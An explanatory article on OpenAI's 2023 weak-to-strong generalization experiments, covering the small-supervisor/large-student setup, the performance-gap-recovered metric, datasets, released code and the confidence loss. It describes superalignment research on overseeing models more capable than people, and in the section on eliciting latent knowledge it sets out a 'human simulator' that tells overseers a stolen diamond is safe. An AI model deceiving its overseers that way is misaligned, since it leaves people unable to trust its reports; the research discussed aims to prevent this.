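# OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization experiments

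## Why OpenAI had small models supervise large ones

Weak-to-strong generalization is an effect in machine learning in which a large language model learns a task from the answers of a much smaller, less accurate model and ends up doing the task better than the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They worked on an OpenAI team that looked for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. No such systems existed to test, so the researchers used small models to stand in for people and large models to stand in for the future systems. The large models outperformed their small supervisors in nearly every setting the group tried, but they usually scored well below what they could have, and the size of the gain varied widely between kinds of task.

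### How a language model learns a task

A language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text comes next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjust it to improve its predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not readily do what a user asks. Burns and colleagues note that this is true even of the base version of GPT-4, the largest model in their experiments.

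Finetuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. For instance, the input might be a film review and the label "positive" or "negative". Researchers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". Some of these labels will be wrong in any large dataset, but researchers still score models against them.

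Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turned base models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Human raters compare several responses to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developers then finetune a separate model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a rater would choose. The reward model scores the assistant's responses, and the developers train the assistant to produce responses that score well. A systematic mistake by the raters can therefore pass into the reward model and from there into the assistant.

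### Where human feedback stops working

RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk on OpenAI's forum, Burns and Izmailov (2024) described an easy case in which a model writes a short program and says that it multiplies numbers by two. Anyone who knows a little programming can read the code and reward this correct description, or mark the model down if it says the program multiplies by four. Burns then asked listeners to imagine a rater who knows nothing about coding and has to give a thumbs up or a thumbs down to a program that seems to work. He said OpenAI already relied on people who understood programming to rate code because ordinary raters could no longer do it.

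Once a model writes code that even the best programmers cannot understand, developers cannot hire anyone to rate it reliably. Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman assistant that generates a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Developers could still collect ratings and finetune a reward model on them, but the ratings would be reliable only for simple programs. It is unclear how that reward model would score a program that no rater understood.

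This was a forecast, made with varying confidence. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the July 2023 announcement of the team, OpenAI wrote that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Five months later, Burns and colleagues concluded from their experiments that RLHF "may scale poorly" without further work.

### The analogy

OpenAI's researchers could not test the alignment of superhuman models directly, for two reasons that Burns gave in his talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in the week of the paper's release. They had no superhuman models, and even with one they would not have known how to measure whether a method had aligned it, since they could not have checked its work. They therefore studied a version of the problem with less capable models, in which small models supervised larger ones.

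A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger model stands in for the superhuman system. The researchers finetune the small model, called the weak supervisor, on ground truth until it does the task moderately well, then have it label examples that it was not trained on. These weak labels correspond to the ratings that people would give to work they only partly understand, many of them right and a good number wrong. The researchers then finetune the larger model, called the strong student, from a base model using only the weak labels. In the widest pairing, the student is GPT-4 and the supervisor is a GPT-2-level model, meaning a small model of the GPT-4 family that the researchers compare with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

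Ground truth stands in for the answers that humans will lack. The student never trains on it, but the researchers can use it to grade the student's work. Nobody could do this for a system whose work is too advanced for anyone available to judge.

The small model is only a stand-in for human supervisors. After the forum talk, a listener thought developers planned to align a weak model and then have it align a stronger one. Burns replied that humans would be the supervisors in real use. He said developers could use a weak model if they wanted, but he guessed that humans would do better.

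Using a small model instead of people as the supervisor made the experiment cheap and quick to repeat with any pair of models and any labelled task. Burns and colleagues also hoped for an immediate use: if GPT-3-level supervision were enough to align GPT-4, developers could align the models of the day with far less human labour. The setup is less realistic, however, because a small model's errors may not resemble a person's. Burns and colleagues listed this among the limits of their analogy.

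### What the setup was meant to test

The experiments tested whether weak labels can draw out an ability that the large model already has, a process Izmailov called "unlocking." The researchers reasoned that a model that can generate complicated code should also "know" whether that code follows the user's instructions, in the sense that pretraining has left information in the network from which the right answer could be computed, whether or not the model's ordinary output reflects it. If so, the labels only have to indicate which of the large model's abilities the supervisor wants, rather than teach the task from scratch, and flawed labels might be good enough for that.

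The reasoning is plausible, but it is an assumption about future models. Writing code and judging code are different skills, and a system could be much better at one than at the other. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their plan rests on assumptions, including that a concept such as honesty will be natural enough to a future model for people to elicit it.

The experiment was meant to draw out abilities the large model already had, not to teach it new ones. OpenAI finetuned the same large model on ground truth and treated its score as the student's upper limit. It then measured success as the fraction of the gap between the supervisor's score and that limit that the student closed. If pretraining had given the large model nothing relevant to the task, weak labels could have drawn out little.

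The experiments left the errors in the labels and tested what the student could learn from them. Scalable oversight, by contrast, aims to improve human judgement by giving supervisors help from AI models. For instance, one model might criticise another's output or break a hard question into easier ones. OpenAI had included both scalable oversight and generalization in the team's founding plan. Burns and colleagues regard the two as complementary, since it would help both to improve the labels and to get models to learn more from flawed ones.

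OpenAI's larger plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use a great deal of computing power to have it work on aligning more capable systems. People would first have to align the researcher itself. Burns and colleagues expected it to surpass people in some important respects, so RLHF alone would probably not be enough, and they proposed weak-to-strong methods as one candidate for aligning it. If people could get such a model to judge safety or honesty reliably, they might turn those judgements into a reward model for training other systems.

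### Two rival predictions

Before anyone ran the experiment, it was reasonable to expect either of two opposite results, and Burns told an audience in 2023 that he had both intuitions at once. A weak supervisor that labels film reviews, for example, might regularly mistake sarcastic praise for sincere praise.

The student might learn to answer as the supervisor would, including the supervisor's mistakes about sarcasm, because every adjustment in training moves the student's answers closer to the weak labels. Izmailov described the limiting case, where with unlimited examples and perfect optimisation the student should reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly and so not improve on them at all.

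The student might instead learn to report whether the reviewer liked the film. A large model has probably learned a good representation of that from pretraining, and the weak labels fit it fairly well because they are mostly right. The student would then get the sarcastic reviews right even though its training labels for such reviews were wrong. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes this as generalizing according to the supervisor's "underlying intent".

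A student model that copies its supervisor and one that does what the supervisor intended give the same answers wherever the supervisor is right. Researchers can therefore distinguish them only where the supervisor is wrong, and they need ground-truth labels to find those cases. A student can also repeat some of the supervisor's errors and correct others.

### Sandwiching and eliciting latent knowledge

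Burns and colleagues argue that most earlier alignment research either studied the supervision of smarter systems in theory and in toy problems, or ran real experiments on people supervising the models of the time, whose behaviour people could still mostly judge. In his 2023 talk, Burns said that the theoretical work addressed the right problem but lacked the cycle of trial and measurement that had driven progress in machine learning, while the experimental work had that cycle but mostly left out the difficulties that would only arise later.

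At least one earlier proposal doesn't fit this division, because its supervisor is less capable than the model. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra observed that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had learned from a large amount of medical text. It could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. She wanted researchers to practise closing the gap between what a model could provide and what people could get out of it.

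Her proposal led to an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get the best possible performance out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. In OpenAI's setup, the small model takes the place of the non-experts, and ground truth takes the place of the experts. The small model's role is much narrower, though. Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment may question the model and use its answers to improve their own judgement, whereas the small model in OpenAI's main experiments only labels a batch of examples.

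The other forerunner is a theoretical problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made it the subject of its first technical report and identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the standard example, which ARC's *ELK prize results* also uses, a camera monitors a diamond. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and hacked the camera so that the picture looks the same. Developers want to train an AI system to answer questions about the diamond truthfully. Training may produce a "direct translator", which reports what the system's own model of the world contains, including any theft. It may instead produce a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would give after looking at the picture, and so reports that the diamond is safe even if it has been stolen.

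The human simulator corresponds to the student that copies its supervisor, and the direct translator to the student that does the intended task. Burns and colleagues therefore present their setup as a general way to study such problems by experiment. But it addresses a weaker question than ARC's. ARC wants a method that works under worst-case assumptions, and even a large average gain in accuracy on test examples cannot show that a method would detect the hacked camera.

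### Publication and the end of the team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. On 14 December 2023, OpenAI published a blog post introducing the team's first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization. It also released code and launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship.

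The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, and on 17 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI no longer had a separate superalignment team. The company said it had begun integrating the work into its other research teams "weeks ago". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about 25 remaining employees received new assignments. Half a dozen unnamed sources told him OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power, and one said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

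The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the peer-reviewed version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) in July, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August, Burns and his co-authors Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left OpenAI.

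## The three training runs and how success was scored

Each experiment used one task, one small model, one large model and three finetuning runs. The first run produced the weak supervisor, the second produced the strong student, and the third set the student's upper limit, which Burns and colleagues call the strong ceiling.

### The procedure

For one task and one pair of models, the steps were:

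1. Split the training examples into two halves, and keep a separate set of test examples.
2. Finetune the small model on the first half, with ground-truth labels. This is the weak supervisor.
3. Run the weak supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
4. Finetune the large base model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of ground truth. This is the strong student.
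5. Finetune another copy of the same large base model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling.
6. Run all three models on the test examples and mark their answers against ground truth.

The student and the ceiling model start out identical, so the difference between their final scores comes mostly from the labels.

The two halves have to be separate because a finetuned model can memorise answers from its training. If the supervisor labelled the first half, it could repeat those answers, and its labels would be more accurate than its score on new examples. The student might then beat the supervisor's test score only because its training labels were better than that score suggests.

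Related examples can leak answers in the same way, so Burns and colleagues kept text examples that share a question or premise in the same half. They had turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis. If the first half paired it with "carbon dioxide" and the label "correct", a supervisor that had memorized that example could reject "oxygen" in the second half without having learned any biology.

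Machine learning researchers often use early stopping, which means keeping the version of a model that scores best on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. Using ground truth to choose the stopping point would give the student help that human supervisors of a superhuman system could not provide. On the text tasks, Burns and colleagues therefore chose the stopping point by how well the student matched the weak labels on the validation set. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the text experiments with public models, followed a similar rule and listed the four sets of examples it requires. The supervisor trains on one set with ground truth, the student trains on a second with weak labels, a third with weak labels determines when to stop, and a fourth with ground truth is used for the test.

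### What the student learns to match

Plain finetuning, which Burns and colleagues call "naive finetuning", trains the student to match the weak labels, with no added technique. On the text tasks, the weak labels are soft labels, meaning probabilities instead of single answers. A supervisor might give a film review a 0.7 probability of being positive.

Training adjusts the student to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the label. If w is the probability that the supervisor gives to "positive" and s is the student's, the cross-entropy for one example is:

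−[w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

If w is 0.7, the cross-entropy is lowest when s is also 0.7, at about 0.61 with natural logarithms. A student that gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of about 1.39, even though both models rate "positive" as the more likely answer. Plain finetuning therefore trains the student to match the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its answers, and the formula doesn't reward the student for being right when the supervisor is wrong.

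### Performance gap recovered

An accuracy figure for the student means little by itself. A student at 76% has improved a lot on a supervisor at 62%, but has gained nothing if its supervisor was already at 76%. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In their forum talk, Burns and colleagues gave the example of a GPT-2-level supervisor with about 62% accuracy and GPT-4 with about 90% when finetuned on ground truth. The gap between them is 28 percentage points. A student at 69% would have gained 7 of the 28 points, for a PGR of 0.25. One at 76% would have gained 14, for a PGR of 0.5, and one at 84.4% would have gained 22.4, for a PGR of 0.8. (These three student scores are arithmetic illustrations, not results.)

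A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as the same model did with ground truth. A PGR of 0 means it did only as well as its supervisor. A student could score 0 by copying its supervisor perfectly or by making the same number of mistakes on different examples. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor. In the example, a student at 59.2% would have a PGR of −0.1.

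A listener at the talk asked whether more data could push PGR above 1. Izmailov replied that values above 1 do occur but usually come from random noise, since the ceiling is meant to be the best the model can do on the task. He mentioned an exception the team had not studied, in which researchers have ground truth for only 1% of the data and weak labels for much more. The student could then beat a ceiling model trained on so little data.

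PGR measures progress from the supervisor's score, regardless of how good that score was. On the text tasks, the two possible answers are equally common in the test set, so guessing gives 50%, and a supervisor at 62% is only 12 points better.

The measure also becomes unreliable when the supervisor and the ceiling are close together. If they are one point apart, a chance half-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its comparisons because the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them. The plotting code that Burns and colleagues released skips any pair whose ceiling is no higher than the supervisor's score, where the formula would divide by zero or a negative number.

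A less accurate student can have a higher PGR. The released code includes an image-recognition experiment in which AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, labels photographs for two stronger models. AlexNet is 56.6% accurate. The first student reaches 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second reaches 66.6% against a ceiling of 74.0%. These figures give PGRs of about 0.67 and 0.57. The second student is nearly five points more accurate, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher.

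Burns and colleagues summarise the text results as the median PGR over 22 datasets. That figure can't be converted back into an accuracy because each dataset has its own supervisor score and ceiling. The same PGR may mean a gain of two points on one dataset and fifteen on another, as in the invented example below.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 60% | 66% | 90% | 0.2 |
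| Dataset B | 70% | 79% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Dataset C | 80% | 82% | 84% | 0.5 |
| Median of each column | 70% | 79% | 84% | 0.5 |

The median student accuracy was 79%. Applying the median PGR of 0.5 to the median supervisor and ceiling accuracies would give 77%, the midpoint between them. The two results can differ because the median PGR comes from dataset C and the median student accuracy comes from dataset B.

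### The models

All the language models in the paper's experiments were base models from the GPT-4 family. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset but differed in scale, which Burns and colleagues measured by pretraining compute, the amount of calculation that went into pretraining. The largest model used roughly ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

A model at GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4, though summaries of the work often say it was GPT-2 itself. Burns and colleagues state in a footnote that their series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in OpenAI's announcement they wrote only of a "GPT-2-level model". The speakers in the forum talk shortened this to "GPT-2", which probably helped the mistake spread. The public code may have added to the confusion, since it does run on the real GPT-2.

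The distinction matters when comparing results. Within one family, researchers can change a model's size while keeping its architecture and pretraining data much the same. Using the real GPT-2 to supervise another developer's model changes all three at once. But a single family is a flawed stand-in for human supervision, because a supervisor and a student with the same pretraining data are likely to have more in common than a person and an AI system. Izmailov acknowledged in the talk that the models start out somewhat similar because they are all pretrained in the same way.

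In the ICML version of the paper, Burns and colleagues plot each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, on a scale for supervisors marked from one ten-millionth to one tenth. Outsiders have to guess where a public model falls on this scale. EleutherAI used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with 8 billion. It assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, the student's compute works out to about one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's. EleutherAI's replication would cover only the lower part of OpenAI's range, and it cannot show what happens when the student is as large as GPT-4.

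### How the three settings differed

OpenAI ran the procedure on text classification, chess puzzles and reward modeling, and the training settings were not the same for all three. In the table, an epoch is one full pass through the training examples, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each adjustment to the network.

| | Text classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
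| Task | Answer a yes-or-no question about a text | Find the best next move | Predict which of two responses a rater preferred |
| Model's output | Probabilities for two classes | A move, written as text | A score for each response |
| Weak labels | Soft | Single answer | Soft |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None | None |

A language model's last layer normally scores every piece of text that could come next. For text classification, Burns and colleagues replaced this layer with one that produces two scores. They initialized the new layer with the old layer's weights for the characters "0" and "1", so it started from weights learned in pretraining.

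For reward modeling, the replacement layer produces a single score. The researchers ran the model separately on both responses, subtracted one score from the other, and used the sigmoid function to turn the difference into a probability. Equal scores give each response a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about 0.73. That probability is the weak label, so the student again learns from the supervisor's uncertainty.

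Chess required no new layer, because the model writes out its move as text. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and the researchers tested on 5,000 more. Each weak label was the single move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability, so the student received the same label whether that probability was close to 1 or barely above the next move's.

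These differences make it hard to explain why results varied between settings. A gap in PGR between chess and text classification, for example, could come from the subject, the form of the answers, the kind of weak label, the number of epochs, the stopping rule, or several of these together. Early stopping can affect the score because some students grew less accurate late in training as they fitted the supervisor's errors.

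### What the researchers held out

Burns and colleagues checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. The checks did not add ground truth to any student's training, but they influenced which methods the researchers kept. Someone who tries twenty techniques and keeps the one with the best ground-truth score may have picked a technique that suits those particular tasks or just got lucky.

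To limit this problem, the researchers held out GPT-4 and about half the text datasets throughout the project. They adjusted the details of their methods on smaller models and, according to the paper's appendix, on 8 of the 22 text datasets. The appendix describes most of the datasets as held out, while the main text gives the share as about half. Results for GPT-4 and the held-out datasets are better evidence that a method works in general than results on the models and tasks used to develop it.

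The precaution guards against methods that fit only the development tasks, but the development process is still unrealistic because the researchers could discard methods that failed on the tasks they did check. EleutherAI similarly concluded that even if a model in real use happens to generalize as intended, its developers need some signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify that it has.

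Repeated checking becomes a larger concern as experiments get easier to run. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The team, which includes Kirchner and Leike from the OpenAI paper, reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. Agents that can test many more ideas than people have more chances to find one that scores well by luck, so held-out tasks and models matter at least as much for this work.

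### The released code

OpenAI published code for the text-classification setup in the repository openai/weak-to-strong. In the README, Burns and colleagues warn that the code is "not well tested" and does not use exactly the paper's settings. They say that in their experience it gives "qualitatively similar results" when the models differ greatly in size and the user averages over several seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples.

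The main differences from the paper's text experiments are:

| | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 family | GPT-2 in four sizes and Qwen, a public model family, in four sizes |
| Datasets | 22 | 5 |
| Related examples | Kept in the same half | Split at random |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None |
| Starting weights of the new layer | Those for "0" and "1" | Zero |
| Weight of the confidence loss | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for others | 0.5 |
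| Period for phasing in the confidence loss | First 20% of training | First 10% |

The confidence loss is an added training term that rewards the student for keeping to its own predictions. In the paper, the term's weight rises steadily from zero to its full value. In the released code, the weight reaches only a tenth of its full value by the end of the phase-in period, then jumps to the full value. Anyone who uses the code to test the confidence loss is therefore testing a slightly different method from the one in the paper.

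The code does not cover chess, and it handles preference data differently from the paper. One of its five datasets contains pairs of conversations between people and an AI assistant, and a rater has marked which conversation in each pair is better. The code trains the model to predict from a single conversation whether the rater preferred or rejected it, whereas OpenAI's reward models scored both responses and compared them. Results on this dataset therefore do not directly test the paper's reward-modeling result.

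A smaller difference, between two scripts in the repository, is how they split the data. In the original script, the ceiling model and the student train on the same half of the data with different labels. A later script saves computing time by training each model size on ground truth once, then using the result both as a supervisor for larger models and as the ceiling for its own size. These ground-truth models all train on the first half of the data and the students train on the second, so a student and its ceiling train on different examples as well as different labels. This adds a little noise to PGR, which is one more reason to average over several seeds.

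## Text classification: results of plain finetuning on weak labels

OpenAI's researchers got their best results on text classification. They converted 22 existing public datasets for testing language models into yes-or-no questions. With plain finetuning, the typical student outperformed its supervisor for almost every pairing of model sizes, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the models and the dataset.

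### The 22 datasets

The datasets that Burns and colleagues list fall roughly into seven kinds:

| Kind | Datasets | Example of what the model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Four parts of ETHICS (justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism) | Whether a person's excuse is valid |
| Common sense | HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, CosmosQA, MCTACO | Whether a way of doing a household task would work |
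| Reading comprehension | BoolQ, DREAM, QuAIL, MultiRC | Whether an answer fits a passage |
| Science | SciQ, OpenBookQA, QuaRTz | Whether an answer to a science question is correct |
| Sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment | Whether a film review is positive |
| Inference and meaning | ANLI, PAWS, WiC | Whether one statement follows from another |
| Grammar | CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English |

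The ethics datasets come closest to the judgements the researchers hoped to eventually get from superhuman models, such as whether an action is safe. Most of the others test knowledge or language skills.

### From multiple choice to yes or no

Some of these datasets already had two possible answers, but many were multiple choice. Burns and colleagues turned each candidate answer into its own item, with the label 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and kept equal numbers of each for every question. An invented question, "Which planet has the shortest year?", would become:

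| Candidate answer | Label | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1 | Yes |
| Venus | 0 | Yes |
| Earth | 0 | No |
| Neptune | 0 | No |

If all four items stayed in, a model could score 75% by always answering "no". With one correct and one wrong answer, that strategy scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The choice of wrong answer also affects how hard the item is, since Venus is a more tempting mistake than Neptune. Burns and colleagues don't explain how they chose the wrong answers.

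The researchers also balanced any other dataset in which one label made up more than 55% of the examples, randomly dropping examples with that label until both labels were equally common. ANLI, for instance, labels a statement by whether it follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither, and the researchers merged the last two labels into "no". If the three labels had been equally common, "no" would have covered two thirds of the examples, and the researchers would have had to drop half of those.

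The conversion made it possible to run one procedure on all 22 datasets and compare the results, but it also changed the tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, so they could not compare the options or rule some out. Their accuracies are therefore not comparable with published scores on the original versions of the datasets.

### Larger students recovered more of the gap

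Burns and colleagues report a PGR above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. In Burns and colleagues' forum talk, Izmailov said it reached 80% in the best cases. These results are based on curves that show the median over the 22 datasets.

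In the talk's example, the supervisor has an accuracy of 62% and the ceiling is 90%. The supervisor gets about 38 of every 100 test items wrong, and its labels for the student would contain errors at a similar rate. The student would get about 32 wrong with a PGR of 20% and 24 wrong with a PGR of 50%. The same model finetuned on ground truth would get 10 wrong.

The labels were more informative than a 38% error rate suggests because they were soft labels, with probabilities that Burns and colleagues found were typically well calibrated. An answer that a supervisor gave a probability of 0.7 was right about 70% of the time, so the student could learn which of the supervisor's answers were close to guesses.

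The rise in PGR with student size was the most encouraging part of the result. Human supervisors' abilities stay roughly fixed while the models keep improving, so what matters is how the benefit of weak supervision changes as the student grows. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a medium-sized student scores 63% against a ceiling of 70%. The researchers then replace the student with a much larger model whose ceiling is 90%. Three invented outcomes show the possibilities:

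| | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Points below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium student | 63% | 70% | 30% | 7 |
| Large student, PGR falls | 63% | 90% | 10% | 27 |
| Large student, PGR stays the same | 69% | 90% | 30% | 21 |
| Large student, PGR rises | 75% | 90% | 50% | 15 |

On the text tasks, PGR rose as students got larger. The larger students had more ability to draw out, and weak labels drew out a greater share of it. If PGR had held steady, students would have improved only in proportion to their ceilings, and if it had fallen far enough, all of the larger models' extra ability would have been wasted.

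This result was not obvious in advance, because a larger network can fit more complicated patterns, including the pattern of a small model's mistakes. Larger students could therefore have copied their supervisors more closely and gained less.

This trend is only limited reassurance, because a student can recover a larger share of a larger gap and still leave more ability unused. In the invented example, the large student has a higher PGR than the medium student but is 15 points below its ceiling, compared with 7 for the medium student. The evidence for the trend also ends at GPT-4, the largest model tested, and the trend did not hold for chess puzzles, where PGR fell as students grew.

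PGR also rose with the size of the supervisor. Better labels produce a better student, but that alone would not raise PGR. If the supervisor's accuracy improves from 60% to 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has to improve from 69% to 79.5% to keep its PGR at 30%. On the text tasks, students improved by more than was needed to keep PGR constant. This fits the researchers' view that scalable oversight and generalization are complementary, at least over the range of models they tried.

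The trends were similar when Burns and colleagues used linear probing, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a new final layer on top of it. They did this for both supervisors and students, on a subset of the text datasets. Full finetuning gave better results, but linear probing was so much faster that the researchers used it to try out new methods before testing them with full finetuning.

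### "About half" or "about 25%"?

Burns and colleagues give several figures for how much of the gap plain finetuning recovers, and the figures differ by more than a factor of two.

| Where the figure appears | Supervisor | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the paper | GPT-2-level model | GPT-4 | "about half", typically |
| Results for the confidence loss | Smallest supervisor | Largest student | About 25%, median |
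| Appendix experiment on imitation | Not stated | Not stated | Around 0.2, average |
| Forum talk | Not stated | Not stated | "like 30%" |

The largest student is GPT-4, so the figures of one half and 25% describe the same student. Both can be right if the GPT-2-level model is not the smallest supervisor, because PGR rises with supervisor size and a larger supervisor could plausibly bring it from 25% to 50%. In the ICML version, Burns and colleagues label the model sizes in one of their chess experiments, and the next size up from the smallest supervisor used roughly 60 times as much compute. If the text experiments used the same series of models, the GPT-2-level model could be that size or larger.

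However, Burns and colleagues never state where the GPT-2-level model sits on their compute scale, and other passages suggest that it is the smallest supervisor. They report that adding the confidence loss raised PGR to nearly 80%, with the GPT-2-level supervisor according to the introduction and with the smallest supervisor according to the results section. If both passages describe the same experiment, the two names refer to the same model, and "about half" is roughly double the median.

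Izmailov's forum talk also supports the lower figure. He said that the confidence loss raised PGR from "like 30%" to almost 80% in certain cases. On many of the datasets where GPT-2, as he called it, supervised GPT-4, he said the loss turned "pretty bad performance" into nearly the full performance of the large model. "Pretty bad" would be an odd description of students that had typically closed half the gap.

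The appendix figure of 0.2 is the baseline for an experiment in which the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, which made copying trivial. PGR fell almost to zero, from "around 0.2" on the original tasks. The baseline is an average rather than a median, and the accompanying plot shows only nine datasets, so a small difference from 25% is unsurprising. The two figures may well describe the same pair of models.

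The better figure to cite for the widest gap is 25%, because Burns and colleagues specify the models and statistic it refers to. "About half" may be correct for a somewhat larger supervisor, or it may loosely summarize the results for the largest students, whose PGR was often above 50%. The ICML version repeats both figures without explaining why they differ.

The choice substantially affects how well plain finetuning seems to work. In the talk's example, GPT-4's accuracy is 76% under one option and 69% under the other. Because 25% is a median, GPT-4 recovered no more than about a quarter of the gap on half of the datasets.

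### Differences between datasets

An appendix to the paper plots accuracy against student size separately for each of the 22 datasets. Each plot has its own scale, which gives a rough idea of how much room there was for improvement.

On three datasets, the accuracy scale runs from 50% to 90%, so the weakest models were probably close to guessing, and the strongest were right about nine times in ten. On another dataset, it runs from 50% to 70%, so the task was hard even for large models finetuned on ground truth. One other scale runs from 84% to 98% and another from 80% to 90%, which means that small models did well on those datasets.

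Recovering half the gap could raise accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on a dataset with a scale from 50% to 90%, but by at most about 5 points on the one with a scale from 80% to 90%.

PGR is hard to interpret on a few datasets. Larger models normally score higher when finetuned on ground truth, but on these datasets accuracy eventually fell as model size increased, an effect called inverse scaling. Burns and colleagues said in their talk that the confidence loss made results worse on two or three of the 22 datasets, and that these tended to be ones where accuracy did not rise consistently with model size.

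Inverse scaling can make a larger student look more successful by PGR even when it is no more accurate than a smaller one. Suppose a supervisor scores 70% and a medium-sized student scores 73% with a ceiling of 80%, which gives a PGR of 30%. If a larger student also scores 73% but its ceiling has dropped to 74%, its PGR is 75%.

Inverse scaling also suggests that the ceiling may not measure everything the large model knows about the task. A larger model from the same family, pretrained on the same data, probably doesn't know less about film reviews or science than a smaller one. When it scores lower after finetuning on ground truth, it is more likely that finetuning failed to bring out what it knew, or that the dataset's labels contain errors that larger models learn more readily. In either case the measured ceiling would be too low, and the student's PGR would overstate how much of the model's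 ability the weak labels drew out. Taking the median over 22 datasets keeps a few such cases from dominating the overall result.

Readers cannot tell which datasets these were. The paper lists the names of all 22 datasets, but Burns and colleagues labeled the 22 plots with numbers in random order, citing confidentiality. The numbers are consistent across plots, so a reader can follow dataset 6, for example, through several experiments without being able to identify it.

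The plots number the datasets instead of naming them, which rules out some of the most useful comparisons. If weak labels had worked well on science questions and badly on ethics, for example, that would be a warning about using them to teach a model what is safe. Knowing the names might also help explain why some tasks are easier to elicit than others, since pretraining is likely to have taught the models more about some datasets than others. Outside researchers can run the released code on datasets they know by name, but they can't match their results to the numbered plots because they have no access to the GPT-4 family of base models.

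## Text classification: the confidence loss and the 80% result

Plain finetuning penalizes the student for every departure from the weak labels, even one that corrects a mistake. Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss to counteract this. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### How the confidence loss works

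As before, w and s are the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to "positive". If h is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, the full training objective is:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, h)

CE is cross-entropy. The first term trains the student to match the weak label, and the second trains it to match its own rounded answer. The weight α sets the balance between them, and setting α to 0 gives plain finetuning.

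Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms combine into one:

loss = CE(s, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

The student trains as before, but on a mixture of the weak label and its own rounded answer. For example, if the supervisor gives a film review a 0.3 probability of being positive and the student currently gives it 0.8, the student's answer rounds to 1.

| | Target | Effect on the student's 0.8 |
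|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 0.3 | Moves down, towards "negative" |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 | Moves down a little, but the target is still "positive" |
| α = 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 | Moves up very slightly |

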